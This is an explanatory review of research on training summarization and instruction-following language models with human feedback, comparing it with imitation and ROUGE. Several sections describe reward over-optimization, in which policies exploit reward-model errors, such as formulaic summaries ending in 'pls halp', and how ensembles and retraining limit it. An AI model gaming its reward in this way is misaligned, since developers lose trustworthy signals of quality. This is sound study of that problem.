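The Reddit imitator scored slightly below a model that had never been fine-tuned for summarization. The feedback policy started from that imitator but scored 0.84 points higher, within 0.15 of a model trained on news summaries. The feedback training evidently helped with more than relationship posts. This is good evidence against the worry about a narrow domain, though it covers only one other kind of text.

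Stiennon and colleagues also suggest that their policies would have scored higher on news if they had written longer summaries. For the larger policy, each additional 100 characters was associated with a score 0.87 points higher. Extending that trend to T5's average length of 316 characters gives a score of about 6.5, higher than any in the table. But the policy's summaries varied little in length (the standard deviation was 30 characters), so the data provide almost no evidence of how it would score at T5's length. It is safer to rely on the team's comparison of summaries of similar length, in which the feedback policy nearly matched T5.

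T5 learned by imitating the CNN/DM references, with no human comparisons, and still scored 0.38 points above them. This is possible because the most probable summary, given everything the model has seen, may avoid the mistakes of individual writers. A model can therefore outdo its references without human feedback when the references are uneven in quality. On Reddit, the supervised models did not outdo the references, which makes them a more informative comparison for the human-feedback models than the references are.

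### Why the first three sentences won

Copying the opening of the article, which requires no training, scored highest. News reporters put the main facts first, which gives this method an advantage, and the copied sentences were also about 1.5 times as long as the references. Stiennon and colleagues used a linear regression to adjust for length and estimated that the copied sentences would still score 5.68 at the references' average length, slightly above the references' 5.54.

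Suspecting an error by the raters, the researchers went through a sample of 143 judgements themselves. In 20 cases the rater had scored the opening sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference. Margins that large in the other direction occurred only 7 times. The 20 references had two main faults:

- Thirteen omitted a key point of the article. The websites had written their highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, but the dataset does not include headlines.
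- Ten contained information that appeared nowhere in the article, so that to a rater it looked invented.

At least three references must have had both faults. Leaving out the 20 cases would close about half a point of the references' 0.69-point deficit. This calculation favors the references somewhat, because it keeps the 7 cases in which they scored higher by just as much. The researchers concluded that the raters had judged reasonably and that using the highlights as reference summaries may be a problem.

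For example, one article was about a Dutch technology firm that had hired pole-dancing robots to draw visitors to an event in London. The highlights describe the robots' old car parts and camera heads and name the show an artist created them for, but don't mention the firm or the event. They scored 3, while the article's first three sentences scored 7. The summary from the model trained to imitate CNN/DM highlights also described the robots' origins without mentioning the firm or the event, and it scored 4. The model had apparently learned to write for readers who had already seen the headline.

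This also affects the earlier experiments, because Paulus et al., Chen and Bansal, and Böhm et al. all computed ROUGE against these highlights. When a policy trained on ROUGE produced poor summaries, the references may have been part of the cause, along with the way ROUGE counts words. Better references would not have stopped ROUGE from rewarding sentence fragments, but they would have pointed the policy towards the right content.

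### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, published four reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). Two of the reviewers wrote that there was little new in its method, since Ziegler and colleagues had already combined a reward model with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper itself says much the same. Its changes were larger models, feedback collected in large batches, closer supervision of the raters and some adjustments to the algorithm. One of the two reviewers nonetheless thought that the scale had probably led to substantially different conclusions from those Ziegler and colleagues reached in 2019.

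One reviewer raised a more serious objection, that the submitted version had not tested its claim against ROUGE. The reviewer pointed out that there would be no point in collecting human feedback if reinforcement learning on ROUGE did as well. The published version does test optimizing ROUGE, but only with best-of-N selection. The reviewer later raised the paper's score from 6 to 7, explaining that the authors had dealt with one of the major concerns.

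Another reviewer wanted more comparisons with other groups' systems, particularly Google's summarizer PEGASUS. Stiennon and colleagues reply in an appendix that the PEGASUS team had used much smaller models on a similar set of Reddit posts and had reported that their summaries were worse than the references. With a limited budget for raters, they preferred to compare against their own supervised models and T5. This is a reasonable explanation, but it leaves the experiment without a comparison to any outside system on the Reddit posts.

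The same reviewer noted that few researchers could repeat the work. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, or more than ten months on one graphics processor, and raters spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. A reviewer who had misunderstood the paper raised its score from 2 to 6 after the authors responded, but that reviewer and another still complained that too many results were in the appendix.

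### The missing baseline

The main weakness in the experiment's design is probably that the two training methods differed in both the kind of human input they used and the care that went into it. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own purposes, while the reward model learned from choices between summaries made by paid raters whom the researchers had instructed, monitored and corrected. Either difference could have produced the gap in performance between the two methods. None of the four reviewers raised this problem.

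To separate them, the team would have had to pay the same raters to write summaries for as many hours as they had spent on comparisons, then fine-tune a model on those summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this, but call the baseline "prohibitively expensive" and leave it to future work. Matching the full effort would have roughly doubled what the team paid raters. But a few thousand carefully written summaries would have cost much less and would have shown whether better examples closed any of the gap.

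The same OpenAI team ran a version of the test a year later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models to summarize novels by summarizing short passages and then combining the results. They wrote that the Reddit reference summaries used in 2020 "are often not good summaries of the original text", and that it remained an open question whether training on feedback beats imitating good summaries. This time the same trained raters wrote the example summaries and made the comparisons. The team then trained models of about 6 billion parameters on passages from the books and had raters score the summaries.

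With 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons, the feedback policy did about as well as a model trained to imitate 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, it clearly outperformed a model trained to imitate 20,000. Adding more summaries to imitate was giving diminishing returns, while adding comparisons was still helping.

Those figures count each summary and each comparison as one label, but a rater could make three comparisons in the time it took to write one summary, so they understate the case for feedback. At that rate, 5,000 comparisons took about as long as 1,700 written summaries. The mixed dataset of 10,000 labels took about a third less of the raters' time than 10,000 written summaries, for the same quality.

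This is the best evidence on what the missing baseline would have shown, although it comes from passages of novels rather than Reddit posts. It suggests that good examples would have made the supervised models more competitive, since Wu and colleagues found no advantage for feedback at the smaller scale when labels were equal in number and quality. It also suggests that feedback would still have done better in 2020, because the team had more than 60,000 comparisons, well past the point at which collecting comparisons became more worthwhile than collecting examples.

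### Better examples for the same Reddit posts

For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues hired experienced annotators to write summaries of at most 48 tokens for 5,000 posts from TL;DR, the dataset OpenAI had used. Raters preferred these summaries to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time, about the same as the 70% that OpenAI's larger feedback policy had achieved against Reddit summaries. The raters and posts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 2020 policy wrote about as well as a careful paid writer, and not much better than people in general.

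Scheurer and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on the 5,000 new summaries. Raters preferred its output to new human-written summaries 28.9% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 43% from 2020, because the new human summaries were much better than the Reddit users' summaries used then. If the log-odds formula holds across both comparisons, raters would have preferred the model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 51% of the time. Imitation with better examples and a far larger model would then have roughly matched the old references, but still fallen short of the 61% that the smallest feedback policy reached. This calculation combines results from different sets of raters, so it is weak evidence on its own.

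In the same experiment, the annotator who wrote the summary for each post also chose between two model-written ones, and Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices. They used it to select the highest-scoring of 64 summaries from an OpenAI model already tuned to follow instructions. Without this selection, that model's summaries beat the new human ones in 22.5% of comparisons. With it, the model did better than every fine-tuned model in the experiment, the best of which won 31.3%.

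For the same number of posts, comparisons were more useful than written summaries. The test is still imperfect, because the reward model chose among the outputs of an instruction-tuned model while the imitator started from plain GPT-3, and because selection requires generating 64 summaries for every one it delivers. But the instruction-tuned model started out behind the imitator, so its instruction tuning can't explain the result. The data collection and human evaluations cost $40,000 in total, so a modest version of the missing baseline was affordable, at least for a well-funded group.

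Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied how to divide a fixed number of labels between written examples and comparisons. One of their four tasks was summarizing Reddit posts, with up to 20,000 labels and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. With fewer than 1,000 labels, training only on written examples did best. With more labels, a larger share of comparisons helped. A set of 5,000 labels, a quarter of them written summaries, did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters written.

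As evidence in the 2020 debate, this result has the same weakness as before, because the written examples were the Reddit users' own summaries and the comparisons came from OpenAI's trained raters. It also relied on a language model, GPT-4o, as the judge. The difference in cost is less certain than the threefold difference in speed on book passages suggests. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written example and $0.67 for a comparison, so the two would cost about the same in some cases.

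Even a comparison with a baseline trained on equally good examples might not isolate the effect of human feedback, because imitation may not be the best way to learn from examples. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 high-quality Reddit summaries and no new human comparisons. The researchers used the summaries to construct artificial preference data, fitted a reward model to it and trained the policy on that reward. This raised the supervised model's win rate from 24% to 33%. Some of feedback's advantage over imitation may therefore come from training on a reward, whatever the source of the data. The experiment doesn't show how much, because its "high-quality" summaries came from a model that had been trained on human preferences.

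## What happens when ROUGE and a learned reward are optimized harder?

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models against ROUGE. They measured how well each score predicted raters' choices, then used each score to select summaries, which raters judged.

### Predicting which summary a rater will choose

The prediction test used pairs of summaries written by the same model with the same sampling settings, so a metric could not do well just by favoring summaries from the better model. The table shows the percentage of rater choices that each predictor matched.

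| Pairs written by | Another rater | 6.7B reward model | 1.3B reward model | ROUGE | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model, Reddit | 68.6 | 70.8 | 65.8 | 57.7 | 54.4 |
| 6.7B supervised model, Reddit | 70.8 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| 6.7B feedback policy, Reddit | 60.4 | 62.3 | 57.4 | 49.9 | 55.8 |
| 6.7B supervised model, news | 66.9 | 66.5 | 64.8 | 55.2 | 62.4 |

ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on the supervised models' Reddit summaries, where guessing would give 50%. Measuring how much each summary copied from the post did about as well. On the feedback policy's summaries, ROUGE did no better than guessing, while the 6.7B reward model still agreed with raters 62% of the time. This was a hard test for the reward model because the policy had been trained to maximize that model's score.

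ROUGE's accuracy fell partly because the feedback policy's summaries differ less in quality, which makes the better one harder to pick. Agreement between two raters also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%. If each rater independently picks the better summary with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so q fell from 0.82 to 0.73. Any metric's lead over guessing shrinks in proportion to 2q − 1, or by about 30%. That alone would take the 6.7B reward model from 69.7% to about 64%, close to the observed 62.3%. It would take ROUGE from 56.9% to about 55%, but ROUGE fell to 49.9%, with a standard error of 2 points. This calculation is rough because the raters' 60.4% has a standard error of 6 points, but it suggests that the reward model's accuracy fell mostly because the pairs were harder, while ROUGE no longer predicted which summary raters would prefer.

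The same arithmetic explains how a reward model can agree with a rater more often than a second rater does. The second rater also makes mistakes, while the reward model averages over thousands of judgements. On the 6.7B supervised model's pairs, a perfect predictor would have agreed with raters about 82% of the time, so a reward model that agrees 70% of the time, as a second rater does, is still well below the maximum.

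### Why ROUGE loses its signal as summaries improve

Some of the supervised models' summaries miss the point of the post. These summaries are likely to share few words with the reference, so ROUGE can detect them. Feedback training makes such failures rarer, and word overlap often doesn't measure the differences that remain.

One randomly chosen pair of the feedback policy's summaries, for example, covers a post by a vet's assistant whose dogs have fleas. The post says that a drug called Comfortis is the only thing that has worked so far, though it may be risky. Both summaries mention failing treatments, Comfortis and the wish for a lasting solution. One wrongly lists Comfortis among the products that fleas are becoming resistant to, while the other says that it is no long-term solution. A rater who has read the post may care about that difference, but the two summaries use much the same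 vocabulary, so the number of words they share with a reference hardly depends on which claim is accurate.

The references also become a worse target as the policy improves. Similarity to the reference can guide a model that writes worse than the reference, but raters usually preferred the larger feedback policy's summaries to the references, so moving closer to the references often made that policy's summaries worse. The probability that the 6.7B supervised model assigns to a summary followed the same pattern. It measures how typical the summary is of a model trained to imitate the references, and it agreed with raters on 54% of that model's own pairs but only 47% of the feedback policy's.

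ROUGE can still rank models correctly when the differences between them are larger. On news articles, ROUGE and human raters both ranked the feedback policies above the supervised models, which were trained to imitate Reddit summaries. On Reddit posts, ROUGE scored the feedback policies slightly below the supervised models, although raters preferred the feedback policies.

### Selecting the best of 2,048 summaries

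Stiennon and colleagues tested optimization with best-of-N selection, generating up to 2,048 summaries of a post with the 1.3B supervised model and keeping the one that scored highest. They ran the test separately with ROUGE, the final 1.3B and 6.7B reward models, and an earlier 1.3B reward model trained on about three quarters as many comparisons.

This method uses only the order of the scores, so the comparison isn't affected by ROUGE running from 0 to 1 while a reward model gives log-odds. With reinforcement learning, the team would have had to choose a suitable penalty β for each score, and a poor choice could have determined the result.

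Stiennon and colleagues plot the results as curves but give no table of values. As N grew, raters' preference for the ROUGE-selected summaries peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than their preference for summaries selected by any of the three reward models. It also fell much faster after the peak.

The final reward models had an advantage because their training data included about 1,700 comparisons between a reference summary and one that an earlier reward model had picked from the same supervised model's output. These comparisons gave them a chance to learn from the mistakes that this kind of selection exposes. The earlier reward model had such comparisons only for this supervised model's predecessors, but it still did better than ROUGE.

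ROUGE also needs a reference summary for each post, and Stiennon and colleagues don't state which one they used. The natural choice is the summary by the post's own author. If they used it, ROUGE did worse despite relying on a reference that a summarizer wouldn't have in practice, since anyone who already has a good reference doesn't need a new summary.

The same choice would also have limited how well ROUGE could do, because the quality of the references limits selecting for similarity to them just as it limits imitating them. The experiment is therefore evidence against ROUGE when the references are Reddit users' summaries. References as good as those Scheurer and colleagues later commissioned would have given ROUGE a better target, but the OpenAI team did not test ROUGE with references of that quality.

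Stiennon and colleagues did not train a policy on ROUGE, but used it to select among summaries written by the supervised model. Selection can only return summaries that this model would write anyway, so it avoids the sentence fragments that Paulus and colleagues obtained by training on ROUGE with reinforcement learning. But selection may be harsher on ROUGE in another way. If ROUGE compares 2,048 summaries with one reference, the highest-scoring summary may be the one that happened to use the same wording. A trained policy doesn't see the reference when it writes, so it can learn only habits that raise the score on average. For the reward models, Stiennon and colleagues found that selection and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, but they report no such check for ROUGE.

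### How far selection moves a model

The KL divergence between best-of-N output and the original model has a simple formula. Rank all the summaries that the model might write by their score, and let u be the share that rank below a given summary. For that summary to win, the other N − 1 draws must all rank below it, so selection makes it N × u^(N−1) times as probable as before. With N = 64, a summary at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as probable, and one at the median almost never wins. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning summaries. If there are no ties, it equals:

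KL = ln N − (N − 1) ÷ N

For N = 64 this distance is 4.16 − 0.98, or 3.2. For N = 2,048 it is 6.6, so generating 32 times as many samples only about doubles the distance. The final feedback policies, trained by reinforcement learning, were further from their starting models, at 18 for the smaller policy and 14 for the larger. At the same average reward, a policy trained by reinforcement learning was further from the supervised model than best-of-N output was, because reinforcement learning also changes the model in ways that don't affect the score. The larger distances therefore don't mean that the final policies had gained more reward.

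### When the learned reward fails too

Optimizing too hard against a learned reward model also makes summaries worse, a problem called over-optimization. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against the earlier 1.3B reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked raters to compare the resulting summaries with the references. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, raters preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the predictions became anti-correlated with the raters' choices, even as the reward kept rising.

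The most heavily optimized policy had a KL divergence of about 250. Its summary for a man who wants to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of quite different posts follow the same template. Somebody stubbornly does something, often despite a "reasonable compromise", which harms several areas of life, and the summary ends with "pls halp". The summaries still convey roughly what each post is about.

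These summaries are much worse than anything the final policies wrote, and developers can avoid them by stopping optimization earlier. A KL penalty, a limit on N or a check with raters during training would each be enough. In practice, the reward models were more useful than ROUGE because quality reached a higher peak and declined only after more optimization.

### What the reward models had learned

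The team tested what the final reward models responded to by altering summaries in known ways and checking whether the scores changed in the right direction. The figures below come from the appendix tables, which differ slightly from the main text.

In 97.4% of cases (97.2% in the main text), the 6.7B model scored the original summary higher than a version with the participants' roles reversed. ROUGE misses this kind of error, such as changing "the dog bit the man" to "the man bit the dog". In 75.5% of cases, the model also scored the first three sentences of a post higher in their original order than when shuffled, whereas shuffling makes little difference to ROUGE.

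The team also asked raters to improve existing summaries with small edits, then had other raters compare the two versions without knowing which was edited. The 6.7B reward model scored the edited summary higher 83.7% of the time, close to the 85.6% of the time that raters preferred it. The gap was wider for edits that shortened the summary, which raters preferred 76.2% of the time and the reward model scored higher only 66.0% of the time. The main text gives these figures as 76.4% and 62.6%. For edits that added length, the reward model's rate was slightly above the raters', at 89.2% against 88.6%. The model had evidently learned to favor length more than the raters did on the same edits.

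In another test, the team added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the version with the added question higher about two thirds of the time, probably because most posts in the training data do ask for advice, so a closing question usually belongs in the summary. An over-optimized policy that ends all its summaries with a plea for help may be exploiting the same pattern, although it was trained against an earlier reward model than the one tested.

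The larger reward model was less susceptible to the question, scoring the original higher 74.5% of the time. But it did worse at comparing a post's title with the same title written twice. It scored the single title higher only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model.

### Measuring over-optimization with an artificial judge

Raters are too expensive for researchers to trace such declines in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with an existing reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the output with the higher score. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized policies against the proxies. At every stage,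 they could compute the gold score without human raters. The policies answered a broad range of written instructions, of which summarization is only one kind.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results well:

Best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how strongly the errors of the proxy pull it down. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak. For best-of-N selection it lies at d = α ÷ 2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that value of d, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at e times that value, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence. (The second formula has an infinite slope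 at zero, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold very close to the start.)

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data with N up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted results from direct preference optimization and related methods. These methods don't use a separate reward model, so removing the reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization.

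Gao and colleagues distinguish random noise in the proxy from systematic errors on outputs unlike those in its training data. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each point of proxy score gained by selection then includes, on average, half a point of gold score and half a point of noise. Such noise slows improvement in the gold score but can't reverse it. The gold score falls only when the proxy makes systematic errors. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on data where longer answers were always better, which may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

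Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty, which Stiennon and colleagues relied on in their summarization experiments, had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. When they compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

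The gold model makes its own mistakes. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, a small proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to N = 1,000, it selected a sentence about tornadoes that had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. Results for single questions are noisy, and the average curves are much smoother. Even so, the experiment measures how far a policy departs from what a reward model scores highly, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation. If raters reward something that nobody wants, the gold score includes that error, so the curves can't reveal it.

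### Do larger reward models or ensembles remove the effect?

Developers can improve a learned reward, which gives it a clear advantage over ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. But these figures are for ordinary pairs of summaries, before optimization has led the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

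Gao and colleagues measured robustness to optimization more directly. In their reinforcement learning runs, α stayed about the same as the proxy grew, while β declined smoothly. Larger proxies therefore allowed more optimization before the gold score peaked, and the peak was higher. More data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little, whatever their size. Even with larger proxies and more data, the gold score fell after its peak, and the results show no proxy size at which β reaches zero.

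Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two cautious ways to do this, which Coste and colleagues introduced in 2023. One uses the lowest score from any model in the ensemble, and the other lowers the combined score when the models' scores differ. Both should catch an odd output that only one model scores highly. They can't help much when all the models make the same mistake. For example, if every model has learned from the same raters that longer is better, the ensemble will give a bloated summary a high score.

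The evidence fits this account. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments in which cautious ensembles substantially reduced over-optimization, especially when the labels were noisy. Ensembles were more robust when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate over-optimization, because all their members shared some failures.

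*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compared reward models with 70 million and 160 million parameters over repeated rounds of reward model and policy training. The larger models did consistently better, and the gain was greatest for ensembles and for the method that takes the lowest score from several reward models. By the fourth round, these methods approached the results of a simpler one, pooling the data from all rounds. Running several reward models also takes more time and memory. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the benefit continues at larger scales.

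Repeated rounds of feedback can reduce over-optimization, since new comparisons can cover the outputs that the last policy learned to produce. Gao and colleagues calculated that if α and β stayed constant between rounds, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add β × d × ln k to the gold score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), likewise concludes that retraining on new feedback slows over-optimization but the gains diminish with each round.

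The number of comparisons also brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score that best-of-N selection could reach, with N up to 8,192. In a simplified theory, they also proved a limit on the gain:

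gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of gold scores among possible responses, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses. If scores are normally distributed, the best of n responses lies only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with n. Once the data run out, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit.

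In the experiments, the peak gold score rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This value is 2.63 for 1,000 comparisons, 3.03 for 10,000 and 3.39 for 100,000, so each tenfold increase in data adds a little less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost equally well, but √(ln M) fitted better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

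The theory also suggests how hard to optimize. The optimal KL divergence grows with ln M, and best-of-N selection produces a divergence close to ln N − 1, so doubling the number of comparisons, M, justifies roughly doubling the number of samples, N. Aouad and colleagues varied the size of the proxies to check their formula, but did not test whether a large enough proxy would prevent the decline altogether. They also used no human raters and trained no policies, and they name both as future work.

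## Does the advantage extend from short summaries to answers and instructions?

Within two years of the Reddit experiment, OpenAI teams had used human feedback to train models to summarize whole novels, answer questions in a paragraph, and follow instructions from OpenAI's customers. These tasks are harder to judge than a 48-token summary, and on all of them raters preferred the models trained with feedback to models trained by imitation.

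### Summarizing a book in parts

A rater needs more than 12 hours to read a novel and another hour to summarize it, so a team can't collect thousands of judgements on whole books. Wu and colleagues therefore used a program to cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. A model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens, with its summaries of earlier passages as context. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, the model summarized each group, and the process repeated until one summary was left. A typical book had about 200 passages and needed three rounds of combining.

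Raters compared each summary only with the text the model had received, so they didn't have to read the book. One such judgement took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a whole book. But neither the model nor the rater had the wider story. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model's summary described this as a marriage proposal.

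For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. Two raters read each book, wrote a summary, and then scored each other's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The feedback policies with 175 billion parameters scored significantly higher than an imitation model of the same size. The gain was smaller at 6 billion parameters. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, scores that human-written summaries sometimes received too. On average, though, the models scored far below the human writers. Their summaries were compared with those of people who had just read the book in order to summarize it, whereas the Reddit policies had beaten summaries that users wrote hastily at the end of a post.

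The best-rated summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* show the gap between the two kinds of model. The feedback policy's summary covers the 2008 election, the healthcare law, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the raid on Osama bin Laden. The imitation model's summary starts with Obama's student years, then mentions that Laura has breast cancer without explaining who she is.

Length can't account for much of the difference. Wu and colleagues asked raters how good each summary was for its length, and found that length had an insignificant effect on the ratings. They also chose the imitation models' sampling settings by their results on the test books, which if anything favors those models. But the feedback policies had learned from many more labels. The team's test with equal numbers of labels, in which feedback did better only at the larger scale, covered single passages, not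 whole books.

More feedback did not always help. Policies trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well on whole books as policies trained on every part, and the last 175-billion-parameter policy was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug.

"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" also reports ROUGE scores on BookSum, a public set of book summaries. Its best policy scored about 3 to 4 points higher on each ROUGE variant than an 11-billion-parameter T5 that another team had trained to imitate BookSum's reference summaries. The ROUGE results agreed with the human ratings in favouring the feedback policies, although these policies were not trained on ROUGE. However, the 6-billion-parameter policy scored only about as well as T5, so the best policy's lead may be due to its larger size. The highest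 ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores came from a program that looks at the reference summary and copies the sentences from the book that most increase its score.

### Answering questions with a web browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model used a text-only browser to search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages from pages, then wrote an answer based on its quotes. The quotes served as references, so raters could check whether a source supported a claim without doing their own research.

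The team collected about 6,200 demonstrations, in which people used the same browser to answer questions, and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model-written answers. The main model, with 175 billion parameters, learned to browse and write by imitating the demonstrations. A reward model trained on about 16,000 of the comparisons then picked the best of 64 answers. Nakano and colleagues also trained a version by reinforcement learning on the same reward. These are the rates at which raters preferred the answers, with a tie counted as half:

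| Answers from | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, best of 64 | Demonstrators' answers | 56% |
| Imitation, best of 64 | Top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |
| Imitation, best of 64 | Imitation alone | 68% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | Imitation alone | 58% |

The 56% result against human demonstrators is more informative than the 69% result against Reddit answers, and Nakano and colleagues also consider it the more meaningful comparison. The demonstrators had the same tools as the model and followed nearly the same criteria as the raters. For the Reddit comparison, the team removed the citations and hired new raters with minimal instructions, so that the result would not depend on the project's own criteria. But many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers, and the model's style differs from that of a Reddit user, which makes a blind comparison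 difficult.

The comparison with the demonstrators also fixes a weakness of the 2020 experiment, because the examples came from trained contractors who were trying to write the kind of answer raters wanted. If the log-odds formula holds across these comparisons, the imitation model alone would have beaten the demonstrators about 37% of the time, and the version with reinforcement learning about 45%. On this estimate, the model outperformed the people it had learned from only when selection was used.

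### Why selection did more than reinforcement learning

Both methods used the same reward model, so the difference lies in how they used it. With selection, the system makes 64 attempts, which may each find different web pages, and the reward model then scores them. A single attempt can't recover from a poor search in the same way. Nakano and colleagues add that the reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation models and from selection, which may have made it less reliable on answers produced by reinforcement learning.

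The KL divergences from the imitation model fit this account. Choosing the best of 64 answers gives a divergence of at most 3.2, by the formula for best-of-N selection. The 175-billion-parameter policy trained by reinforcement learning had a divergence of about 12, nearly four times as large, but improved less. Combining the two methods hardly improved on selection alone. One reason may be that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, so choosing among them helps less.

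Selection requires the system to browse and write 64 times for every answer it delivers, whereas reinforcement learning does most of its computation once, during training. Nakano and colleagues found reinforcement learning useful mainly when little computing power was available for each answer.

WebGPT still lacks the baseline that was missing in 2020, an imitation model given the same amount of human work. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, because raters had to check claims against the references. In the time spent on all the comparisons, people could have produced about 14,400 more demonstrations, more than tripling the number. According to Nakano and colleagues, doubling the demonstrations raised the imitation model's reward score by about 0.13. At that rate, the extra demonstrations would have added about 0.22, enough for raters to prefer the improved model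 to the original 56% of the time.

That is close to the 58% for reinforcement learning and well below the 68% for selection. The estimate extrapolates a trend beyond the data and relies on a reward model's score, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning was worth the raters' time. But it suggests the comparisons were worth collecting for a developer who had the resources for selection.

Poorly tuned baselines can also exaggerate the benefit of feedback. Nakano and colleagues report that much of the gap they first saw between reinforcement learning and imitation closed after they tuned the imitation model's training time and sampling.

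### Following instructions

Summarizing and answering questions are each a single task with fairly clear standards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to whatever OpenAI's customers typed into its online testing page. Nearly half of these prompts asked for a piece of writing, and only about 4% asked for a summary. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, are the direct forerunners of chat assistants.

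About 40 contractors wrote answers for the models to imitate, in a training set of about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked four to nine model outputs for each prompt in another set of 33,000. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the rankings gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the policies had 1.3, 6 or 175 billion.

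In the best-known result, raters preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to outputs from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This shows how much training on human data can do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because InstructGPT had learned from both human-written answers and human rankings of outputs, while GPT-3 had learned only to continue text from the internet. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, but that fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of instructions being followed.

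In the comparison most relevant to feedback, InstructGPT's outputs won 73% of the time against those of the 175-billion-parameter model that imitated the contractors' answers. As with WebGPT, the examples were good, but the two models used unequal amounts of human work. No model was trained on the extra answers the contractors could have written in the time they spent ranking.

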